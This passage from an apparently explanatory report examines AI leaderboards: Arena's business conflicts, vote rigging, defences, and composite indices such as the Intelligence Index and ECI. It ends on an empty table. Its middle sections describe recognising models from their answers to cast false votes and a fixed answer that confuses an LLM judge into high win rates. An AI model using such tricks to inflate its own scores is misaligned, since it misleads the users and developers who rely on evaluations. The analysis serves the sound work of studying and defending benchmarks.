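Arena raised $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation in January 2026, after raising $100 million the previous May (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $100 million by June, more than three times the December level. Customers pay by usage, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this income is not recurring. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according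 to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

When Arena announced that funding round, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use and said it was taking on that role, according to 凤凰网's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). But Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when bond issuers pay them for ratings.

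None of this is evidence that paying customers get better scores, and because scores come from users' votes, there is a limit to how much Arena could favor a customer without changing the data. The conflict of interest matters more for Arena's rules. Publishing every private score or capping the number of variants would make the leaderboard more informative for buyers, but developers who test heavily would not welcome either change, and some of them may be Arena's largest customers.

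## False votes and fooled judges

Testing many variants or tuning a model for Arena changes what people vote on, but the votes are still honest. Someone who wants a model to rise could instead vote for it regardless of what it wrote, though they would first have to identify its answer. The models' anonymity is the main safeguard against false votes, and it is weak because models have recognisable habits.

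### Recognising a model by its answers

Arena's filters catch most people who ask a model its name, but ordinary answers can also identify a model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested this with Arena's developers in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With the best prompts, the classifiers distinguished most models from the rest with over 95% accuracy. Classifiers that used only answer length were 63% to 78% accurate on English prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

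Identifying the target model's answers is harder on a live site than in the test, where half of the answers came from that model. If Arena gave 100 models equal chances, each would appear in only 2% of battles. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the other battles would then make more than two wrong flags for every correct one. This rarity protects established models better than new ones, which Arena shows more often. Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the site for *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), and 20% of the answers came from a single family of models that its developer released two days later.

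Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer, with about 79% accuracy. In a test on answers from the live site, using questions absent from its training data, it correctly identified three models in 161 of 180 cases. Developers can identify their own models even more easily, since they know them well and often run the servers that answer Arena's prompts.

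### How many false votes would move a model

Researchers have estimated this by adding false votes to copies of Arena's past data. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the cheat recognizes the target model with 95% accuracy and votes only when it seems to be present. Min and colleagues had the cheat vote in every battle. A vote between two other models can also help the target, because the Bradley-Terry fit links all the scores. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment on a smaller data set with 55 models.

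| Simulation | Real votes in the data | False votes | Battles the cheat must enter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | 696 | 45,000 | From 2nd to 1st |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | 3,127 | 206,000 | From 5th to 1st |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | 381 | 24,000 | From 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 20,000 | Up about 10 places on average |
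| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | Up by as many as 20 places |

The number of battles matters more for a defender than the number of false votes, since a site can notice and limit someone who enters 45,000 battles. Min and colleagues write in their summary that "only hundreds" of rigged votes can improve a ranking. That may be true of one place in a crowded part of the table, but their ten-place gains took 20,000. For those gains, they also assumed that the cheat knew every model's name. When half the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places.

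Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. Gaining two or three places took up to 2% of all votes, which would be about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard today. But a new model is much easier to move because its score is based on few votes. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, about 125 false wins against equally rated opponents would raise a model with 4,300 votes by 10 points, while a model with 41,000 votes would need about 1,200. A leaderboard therefore most needs protection in the days after a model's launch, when its result also gets the most publicity.

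Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, report that reversing three votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. An outsider, who can't reverse other people's votes, would have needed to add nine. When the researchers required a lead larger than the margins of error, changing a ranking took about 13 times as many actions on average, so readers who treat small gaps as ties are fairly well protected against small-scale manipulation.

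Some manipulation needs no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by as many as 15 places by adding real battles in whichever language suited each model best. Those votes could all be sincere, so a filter for dishonest votes would miss them. Adding up to ten copies of a well-chosen rival also raised models by as many as 15 places, because the model being promoted did better against that rival than other models did.

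All of these rank changes happened in simulations. On the live site, Min and colleagues tested only recognition. Zhao and colleagues showed that their program could get past Arena's bot checks in October 2024, but voted for a tie every time to avoid affecting the rankings. None of the studies documents a real attack, and Arena said in early 2025 that it was not aware of any. This is only mildly reassuring, since careful cheating would be hard to notice.

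### Careless voters

Zhao and colleagues also simulated voters who click without reading, by replacing a share of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracking the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. With 1%, none moved more than two places. Because the two large moves went in opposite directions, they probably reflect noise among closely ranked models rather than a bias towards weak ones. Nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless.

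Disagreement with other voters is not enough to identify people who cast false votes. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with clear criteria and no time limit. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A site that removed everyone who disagreed would lose many careful voters. Comparing people's overall rankings of models might work better, since individual disagreements partly cancel out.

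### Defences and their price

Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + battles × price per battle + cost of recognising the model

They estimated that an attack on an undefended site would cost $440, all of it for collecting answers to train the classifiers. Arena already had bot checks and other protections, so the estimate doesn't apply to the real site. Most defences increase one of the first two parts of the cost, but each also makes the site lose some honest votes.

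Requiring voters to log in with an email address or phone number makes each extra account more expensive. Most honest voters already have an email address or phone number, but some will leave rather than sign in, and those who stay may ask different things when they are not anonymous.

Rate limits force a cheat to use more accounts. At 100 battles per account, the 45,000 battles in the table would take 450 accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the limit at the number of queries a typical user makes. If "typical" means the median, this would restrict half of all honest users. Arena would also lose a lot of data from its most active voters, although those few people would then have less influence on the rankings.

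A bot check on every vote makes cheating slightly more expensive and is a small annoyance for other voters. Rejecting repeated prompts could add far more to the cheat's costs. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing a classifier for each new prompt costs about $2.20, or about $99,000 for 45,000 battles. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on new prompts, so the real cost may be much lower. Rejecting repeated prompts would also discard honest votes from people who try the same question on several pairs of models.

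In September 2025, Arena added a filter for anomalous voters. It is meant to remove arbitrary votes, which suggests that it targets carelessness rather than fraud. A cheat can evade this kind of test by casting some normal votes. In Min and colleagues' simulation, mixing in about 20% normal votes lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the cheat's gain by less than 15%. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate scores would make it easier to detect cheats who imitate normal voters, but the leaderboard would then be less accurate for every reader.

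Min and colleagues also tried deleting surprising results. Their strictest version dropped a vote whenever the loser had been at least a 70% favourite, which reduced the cheat's gain from about ten places to six or seven. That reduction isn't worth the loss of honest votes, because if a model fairly wins 70% of its battles against another, the filter deletes the other 30% and makes the stronger model look unbeatable.

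Blocking people who view many battles without voting works better against a cheat who waits for one model to appear. In Min and colleagues' test, it removed about 80% of the cheat's gain even with a limit of 100 skipped battles in a row. Few honest users would reach that limit, though people who visit Arena for free answers might.

Hiding identifying text has a more basic limit, because a model's word choice and the length of its answers can also identify it. A site could have another model rewrite every answer in one style, but people would then be voting partly on the rewriter's work.

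Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering manipulation through prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving the groups equal weight. They also tested a defense against added copies, a version of the Bradley-Terry fit that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Login and rate limits seem the most worthwhile of all these measures, because they make every kind of false voting harder without requiring anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable.

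### When a model is the judge

Using a model as the judge removes the problem of dishonest voters, but the model being tested can influence the judge through its answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three popular benchmarks graded by a version of GPT-4. They submitted a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
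|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Responses that simply asked the judge for a good grade had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval. The successful text, prepared without using the benchmarks' questions, confused the judge about which parts of its input were the answers to compare. AlpacaEval's correction for length raised the text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the useless answer was short.

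Anyone who read a few of these answers would see the trick at once. The researchers warned that a determined cheat could write subtler ones, perhaps hidden in a reasonable reply. The experiment used a judge from 2023, so its win rates are weak evidence of how easily today's judges can be fooled. But other judges share the underlying weakness, because any language model that grades text has to take that text as input. People who run such a benchmark can at least submit a few constant answers themselves and read a sample of the winning answers.

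### Arena's automatic votes

Arena began using a different kind of judge on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Its AutoEval scores come from a reward model trained on millions of past votes. The model scores each answer separately, so an answer has no side-by-side layout to disrupt, although unusual text might still raise its score.

To rate a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference becomes a probability that people would prefer the new one:

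P(new answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of new answer − score of old answer))

A difference of 1 gives 73%. Arena combines these fractional votes with human votes on the other models and fits the scores in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour. The leaderboard labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and rating models released later. The automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. These results are strong evidence that AutoEval can roughly place a new model. It is less useful for deciding first place, because the leading models are often only a few points apart.

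AutoEval also protects a new model's first score from false votes, when a few of them would have the most effect. But the score then depends on one judge, the reward model, whose mistakes don't average out. If it overestimates an evenly matched model's chance of winning by two percentage points, that model gains about 14 points. Adding more automatic votes would shrink the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

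The reward model can learn any consistent bias in past votes, such as a preference for long or flattering answers or a failure to notice factual errors. It may also learn from false votes that got past the filters. Arena acknowledges that tastes change, that differences between models are becoming subtler, and that ties, long conversations and code are difficult to judge. A model with an unfamiliar style could therefore get a misleading score until people have voted on it.

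Developers might also tune their models to score well with the reward model. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the best candidates from a large pool, which would make it easy to try many variants. The winner might be the one whose style the reward model overrates most, and repeating the automatic test would not reveal this. Arena's published tests don't address this risk because they measure how well AutoEval predicts votes on models built without it.

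An earlier LMArena experiment used a more suitable design. The team trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Repeating this with AutoEval's reward model would show whether people still like the answers of a model trained to score well on it.

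## Building a composite index

On Arena, users choose the tasks and decide by voting which qualities matter, but in a composite index the builder makes those choices. The builder must select the tests, decide who runs them, put the scores on one scale, weight them and deal with missing results. None of these steps has a single right answer, and any of them can change which model comes first.

### Which tests, and who runs them

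Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that report Elo-style ratings. To keep CritPt v2 hard, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of its 70 research-level physics problems, the ones that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The remaining 40 separate the leaders better, but a weaker model that can solve only some of the dropped problems now scores zero.

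Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, which is expensive, but small differences in procedure can matter a lot. GDP.pdf, for example, is Surge AI's set of 100 questions about long professional documents. Surge sends each model the original file and has Gemini 3.5 Flash grade the answers, while Artificial Analysis sends extracted text and page images and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, although the questions are the same.

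Formatting rules can also affect a model's rank. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a smaller version of Stanford's HELM, ranked GPT-4 Turbo below the older GPT-4 because Turbo followed instructions less well. Its tests could mark a correct answer wrong if it came in the wrong format. This scoring is reasonable if a program will read the answer, but it is of little use to a person who just wants the answer.

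Epoch AI combines its own test results with those from independent leaderboards and developers, so it can cover many more models and tests, including old ones that nobody is likely to run again. But these sources use different harnesses, and a developer may publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch and the independent leaderboards publish both good and bad scores, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

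### The Intelligence Index

The table lists the weights in version 5.0.1, from November 2026, which add up to 25% in each category. The last column shows how many index points a model gains by fully solving one more task.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produces files for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% | Uses a rating |
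| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers 100 questions about long documents | 5% | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Makes 132 changes to open-source software | 15% | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes 66 computing tasks from a command line | 10% | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Completes 70 research tasks from a command line | 15% | 0.21 |
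| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves 40 physics problems | 10% | 0.25 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answers 3,000 factual questions or declines | 15% | 0.003 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% | 0.01 |

The index gives the same weight to a physics test with 40 problems and to HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, so one physics problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. A few problems that happen to suit one model can therefore move its index score noticeably. For AA-Omniscience, the last column counts only accuracy, which has a weight of 10%; the other 5% is for not making up answers.

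The categories also overlap more than you would expect from their names. Most of the science category is command-line work, as is part of the coding category. Together with FrontierCode, these tests make up 40% of the index, so a model that is good at working in a terminal or code repository gains in two categories.

Tests that rely at least partly on model judges make up 60% of the index. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, the judge only has to compare an answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for style to affect the result. Judging is harder on AA-Briefcase, where models compare two pieces of work and choose the one with the better analysis or presentation.

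AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis converts it as follows:

contribution to the index = 15 × (Elo − 500) / 2000, with the fraction limited to between 0 and 1

A rating of 500 or less adds nothing to a model's index score, and a rating of 2500 or more adds the full 15 points. Between those limits, every 100 rating points add 0.75 index points, the same gain as scoring 5 percentage points higher on FrontierCode or 7.5 higher on HLE-Diamond. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000, so it gets 3.75 of the 15 points.

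The choice of 2000 as the divisor therefore affects how much each rating point counts. Dividing by 1000 would double each point's value, even though the table would still list the weight as 15%. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps later models from changing older scores, but two models added months apart may have ratings based on different opponents.

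### How weights and scales change the order

A model leads another on a weighted average if its advantages, multiplied by their weights, add up to more than its disadvantages, multiplied by theirs. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 34% to agents (the category it now calls knowledge work), 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general. Suppose models P and Q are equally good at coding and science, P is 10 points better in the general category, and Q is 8 points better at knowledge work. With these weights, Q leads by 0.92 points, because its advantage adds 2.72 points to its average and P's adds 1.8.

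| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Score with equal weights | Score with June 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 52.5 | 51.8 |
| Model Q | 58 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

P leads with equal weights and Q with the June weights, although neither model has changed. Both sets of weights are defensible. Readers should therefore check the category scores before choosing between two models half a point apart.

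Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the right weights depend on the work. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for several professions, built mostly from the same tests. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index but 5% of the legal index. Avoiding made-up answers counts for 15% of the legal index, three times its weight in the general one.

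These weights reflect how often each capability appears in a field's tasks. That is a sensible starting point, but a rare error can matter more than a common one. A lawyer may rarely find an invented court case in a draft, but a single one in a filing could do more harm than months of slightly worse drafting. A firm that uses one of these indexes might want to give more weight to the errors that would harm it most.

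Even equal weights don't give tests equal influence, because a test on which all the models score about the same hardly affects the ranking. This happens in the newer HELM leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, such as *HELM Arabic* (2025), which rank models by their average score. Another of these leaderboards ranks eleven models on five equally weighted long-document tasks. Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88 on one question-answering task, but only from 0.11 to 0.176 on summarising novels, where the score measured word overlap with a reference summary. The range was almost five times as wide for question answering, so that task had much more influence on the ranking. Llama 4 Scout wrote the highest-scoring summaries but finished eighth overall.

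One remedy is to rescale each task's scores so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. With the published scores, this would move Gemini 2.0 Flash from third place to fifth, though the models in second to fifth place are very close under either method. But rescaling makes each model's score depend on which other models are included. If someone adds a model that summarises very badly, the other models' summarisation scores move closer together, and the overall order may change again.

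The scoring rule within a test has a similar effect. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per question, and its main score counts only answers that meet all of them. If one model meets 95% of the criteria and another meets 90%, with failures spread at random, the first would meet every criterion on about 51% of the questions and the second on about 25%. That difference adds 1.3 points to the gap between them on the Intelligence Index, compared with 0.25 if the test averaged the criteria. The stricter rule makes sense if one error ruins a document, but it exaggerates the difference for a user who can easily fix a missing detail.

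### When results are missing

A weighted average requires a score for every test. Artificial Analysis can produce all of these scores, but some models can't attempt every question. For example, 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't read images receives only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all of them. This could lower the model's index score by up to 2.7 points. That is fair when measuring general ability, but a buyer who only works with text may want to ignore the loss.

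Epoch AI can't fill its table this way, because nobody has run most models on most benchmarks. Averaging whatever scores exist would give absurd results. In Epoch AI's data on three mathematics tests, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has only one score, 91% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. GPT-5 at medium effort has 87% on a set of contest practice papers and 25% on FrontierMath, an average of 56%. The small model would rank far ahead because its only score is from the easiest test.

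### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI avoids this by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's capability together. The approach is similar to item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research. The data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible results were missing.

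The formula for the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Solving the formula for the difference between them gives:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. They have never taken the same test. A third model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model's capability is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 36 points harder, and the new model is 36 points more capable than the old one.

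In this example, the comparison depends entirely on one model that links the two tests. If that model had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the estimated gap would be 43 points. A similar change in the middle of the scale, from 50% to 55%, would move the estimate by only 2 points. The real index uses many overlapping results, which also make it possible to estimate the slopes.

This is why Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after normalisation, to enter the ECI. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1.

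Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit values to the scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which starts with a wide range of values and gives more probability to those that explain the scores well. The fit makes no assumptions about a model's release date, maker or training compute. Because some benchmarks are noisier than others, it also estimates how far scores on each one tend to fall from the curve. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and Epoch AI publishes a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

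The formula depends only on the slope multiplied by the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points on the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models have no margin of error as a result, and the ranges for the other models describe where they fall relative to these two.

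### What a slope does

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

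ARC-AGI separates models sharply within a narrow range, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wide range. At an ECI of 170, the formula predicts scores of 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would leave much room for improvement.

The slopes also determine how much each test counts. If the two benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI score would carry about seven times as much weight as a WeirdML score when estimating the capability of a model near 145. Near 170, WeirdML would carry almost three times as much weight as ARC-AGI. Epoch AI doesn't set these weights by hand, which removes one chance to favour a particular model. But it still chooses the benchmarks, and adding five mathematics tests would pull the index towards mathematical ability.

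Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet. Nearly all the scores were on the flat bottom of the curve, where large differences in difficulty produce almost the same score. The estimates should improve as better models take these tests. Epoch AI refits everything together when it adds data, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even when its own scores have not changed.

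### How much a 5-point lead means

For a model with an ECI score of 145, a gain of 5 points should add about 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML. When the index launched, a 5-point gain also roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. That relationship may have changed since.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, a 5-point lead amounts to about four months of progress. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but according to Epoch AI the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A company that needs several months to adopt a new model may find that other models have caught up by the time it finishes.

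A 5-point lead can also be partly chance. If two models had ranges as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's and their errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be almost 5 points. The leader would probably be better, but the size of its advantage would be uncertain.

### Merging ranks instead of scores

An index can also avoid deciding what a point on each test is worth by using only the order of the models. *HELM Lite* did this with the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. Liang and colleagues considered averaging the scores but thought it dubious to combine different kinds of measurement, such as exact matches and translation scores. They acknowledged that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

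That dependence can reverse the order of two models. For example, model A beats model B on three of five tests, and then someone adds model C, which is worse than B on every test.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Test 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Test 3 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Test 4 | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| Test 5 | 40 | 44 | 42 |
| Win rate without C | 60% | 40% | |
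| Win rate with C | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Average score | 60.0 | 55.6 | 48.8 |

B overtakes A because B beats C on all five tests, while A beats C on only three. No score for A or B has changed, and A has the higher average score with or without C.

Adding a model can also change the order of the others in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a set of history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. This method gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus was third. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind two models it had outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

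### What Arrow's theorem implies

A cleverer way of merging ranks can't solve the problem completely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to benchmarks, with tests as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three models and two tests, no method that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order for every possible combination of rankings.
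- If every test ranks A above B, so does the index.
- No single test always decides the order by itself.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each test ranks those two.

The mean win rate fails the last condition, as the example with C shows. Deciding each pair of models by a majority of tests would satisfy it, but the results can be circular, as with votes on Arena. Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on a set of logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers searched for such circles in 57 subjects and found at least one in 51. This shows that circles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison contains one.

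Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real tests produce a narrower range. Majority voting works if the models can be lined up, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point on the line and falls with distance on either side. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried. A builder can check for the pattern before relying on majority voting, although adding a new model could break it.

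The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because averaging uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But averaging assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another, or some stated multiple of it. If tests 4 and 5 in the example had reported their results out of 1,000 and the builder had averaged the raw numbers, B would have led A by 232 to 222. Converting every score to a percentage fixes that, but the two ways of scoring GDP.pdf both give percentages, and one makes the same gap about five times as large as the other. The ECI estimates its conversions from data, but it assumes that a single kind of capability explains the scores on all the tests.

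*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the original HELM paper, avoided a single score because the researchers doubted that any way of combining results would suit every preference and situation. HELM's later leaderboards switched from win rates to average scores, which are easier to read and don't change when another model is added. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ruled out new HELM evaluations from June 2026.

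### Diversity against stability

A builder can make an index more stable by choosing tests that agree with each other, but then the extra tests add little information. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured this trade-off in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They defined diversity as how much the tests disagree in ranking the models. To test stability in the win-rate benchmarks, they searched for the models whose addition would most change the order of the top 20%. For the score-averaging benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that test by the same proportion, so it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight.

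More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and changes in the models' ranking was 0.96 for score averages and 0.61 for win rates. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive changes, so their results describe the worst case, not the usual effect of adjusting the weights. Some correlation is inevitable, since no set of weights can change the ranking if all the tests rank the models the same way.

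The result for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models on six varied tests, is more worrying because it needed only moderate changes to the weights. Even when no test could lose more than half its weight, some choice of weights moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places. An index that combines such varied tests should publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights and see whether the model they want still ranks ahead.

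## How composite indices mislead

A well-designed index can become misleading within months, as models approach the maximum score on its tests and developers learn what is in them. The remedies also have drawbacks. Replacing old tests changes every model's score, and hiding the questions makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

### Tests that have become too easy

The ECI formula shows why a model far above a benchmark's difficulty gains almost nothing from getting better. One more point of capability raises the expected score by about:

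gain = slope × score × (1 − score)

This is largest at a score of 50% and falls towards zero near 100%. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the same five-point improvement has very different effects.

| Improvement in ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 150 | 47.9% to 72.4% | 24.5 |
| 155 to 160 | 88.2% to 95.5% | 7.3 |
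| 165 to 170 | 98.4% to 99.4% | 1.0 |

If an index gave ARC-AGI a weight of 10%, the first improvement would add about 2.5 points to the index and the last would add 0.1. Steady progress could therefore look like a slowdown. Saturated tests also shrink the gaps between models' index scores. If two models both score 97% on three of ten equally weighted tests, and one leads by 10 points on each of the other seven, their index scores differ by only 7 points.

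The ECI handles this better because its fit treats a near-perfect score as weak evidence. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. The post assumes that scores are equally noisy across the scale. If noise shrinks near the ends, as Epoch AI assumes, the second margin would be about 1.7, still more than twice the first. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the estimates more near the top of the scale.

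Saturation is easy to spot when the leading models all score near the maximum. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 96.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.7% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Saturation is harder to identify when scores level off well below the maximum, because a faulty grader may be the cause. Stanford University (2025) describes a benchmark that marked "$5.00" wrong because the listed answer was "$5". The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) points to growing evidence that apparent plateaus can come from errors by model judges. An expert review of a sample of the leaders' "wrong" answers is worthwhile before concluding that models have stopped improving on a test.

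### Scores that change when the tests do

The usual remedy for saturation is to replace the test. Artificial Analysis did this repeatedly in 2026, and the changes raised some scores and lowered others.

| Version of the Intelligence Index | Main changes | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | Dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025; added tests of office work, factual reliability and physics | Top score fell from 73 to about 50 |
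| 4.1, June | Dropped IFBench; moved three tests to harder versions | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61 to 56 |
| 4.1.1, August | Replaced three graders; updated a customer-service test | Most models moved by less than a point |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | Dropped GPQA Diamond and the customer-service test; added AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA; moved to a harder Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 to 51 |
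| 5.0, October | Dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science; replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond | GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 |

Saturation was the main reason for the early removals. VentureBeat noted in *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* that AI companies' marketing had long cited the three tests dropped in January. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September for the same reason.

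The top published score was 73 in late 2025, 50 in January, 63 in August, 53 in September and 58 in October. The scores fell because the tests changed, even though the best models were improving throughout.

A new version of an index can also change how models rank. The table below compares published scores for the same models, on the assumption that the effort settings were the same. The version 4.0 scores are from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings made nine days before version 4.1 came out.

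| Model | Score in the older version | Score in the newer version |
|---|---|---|
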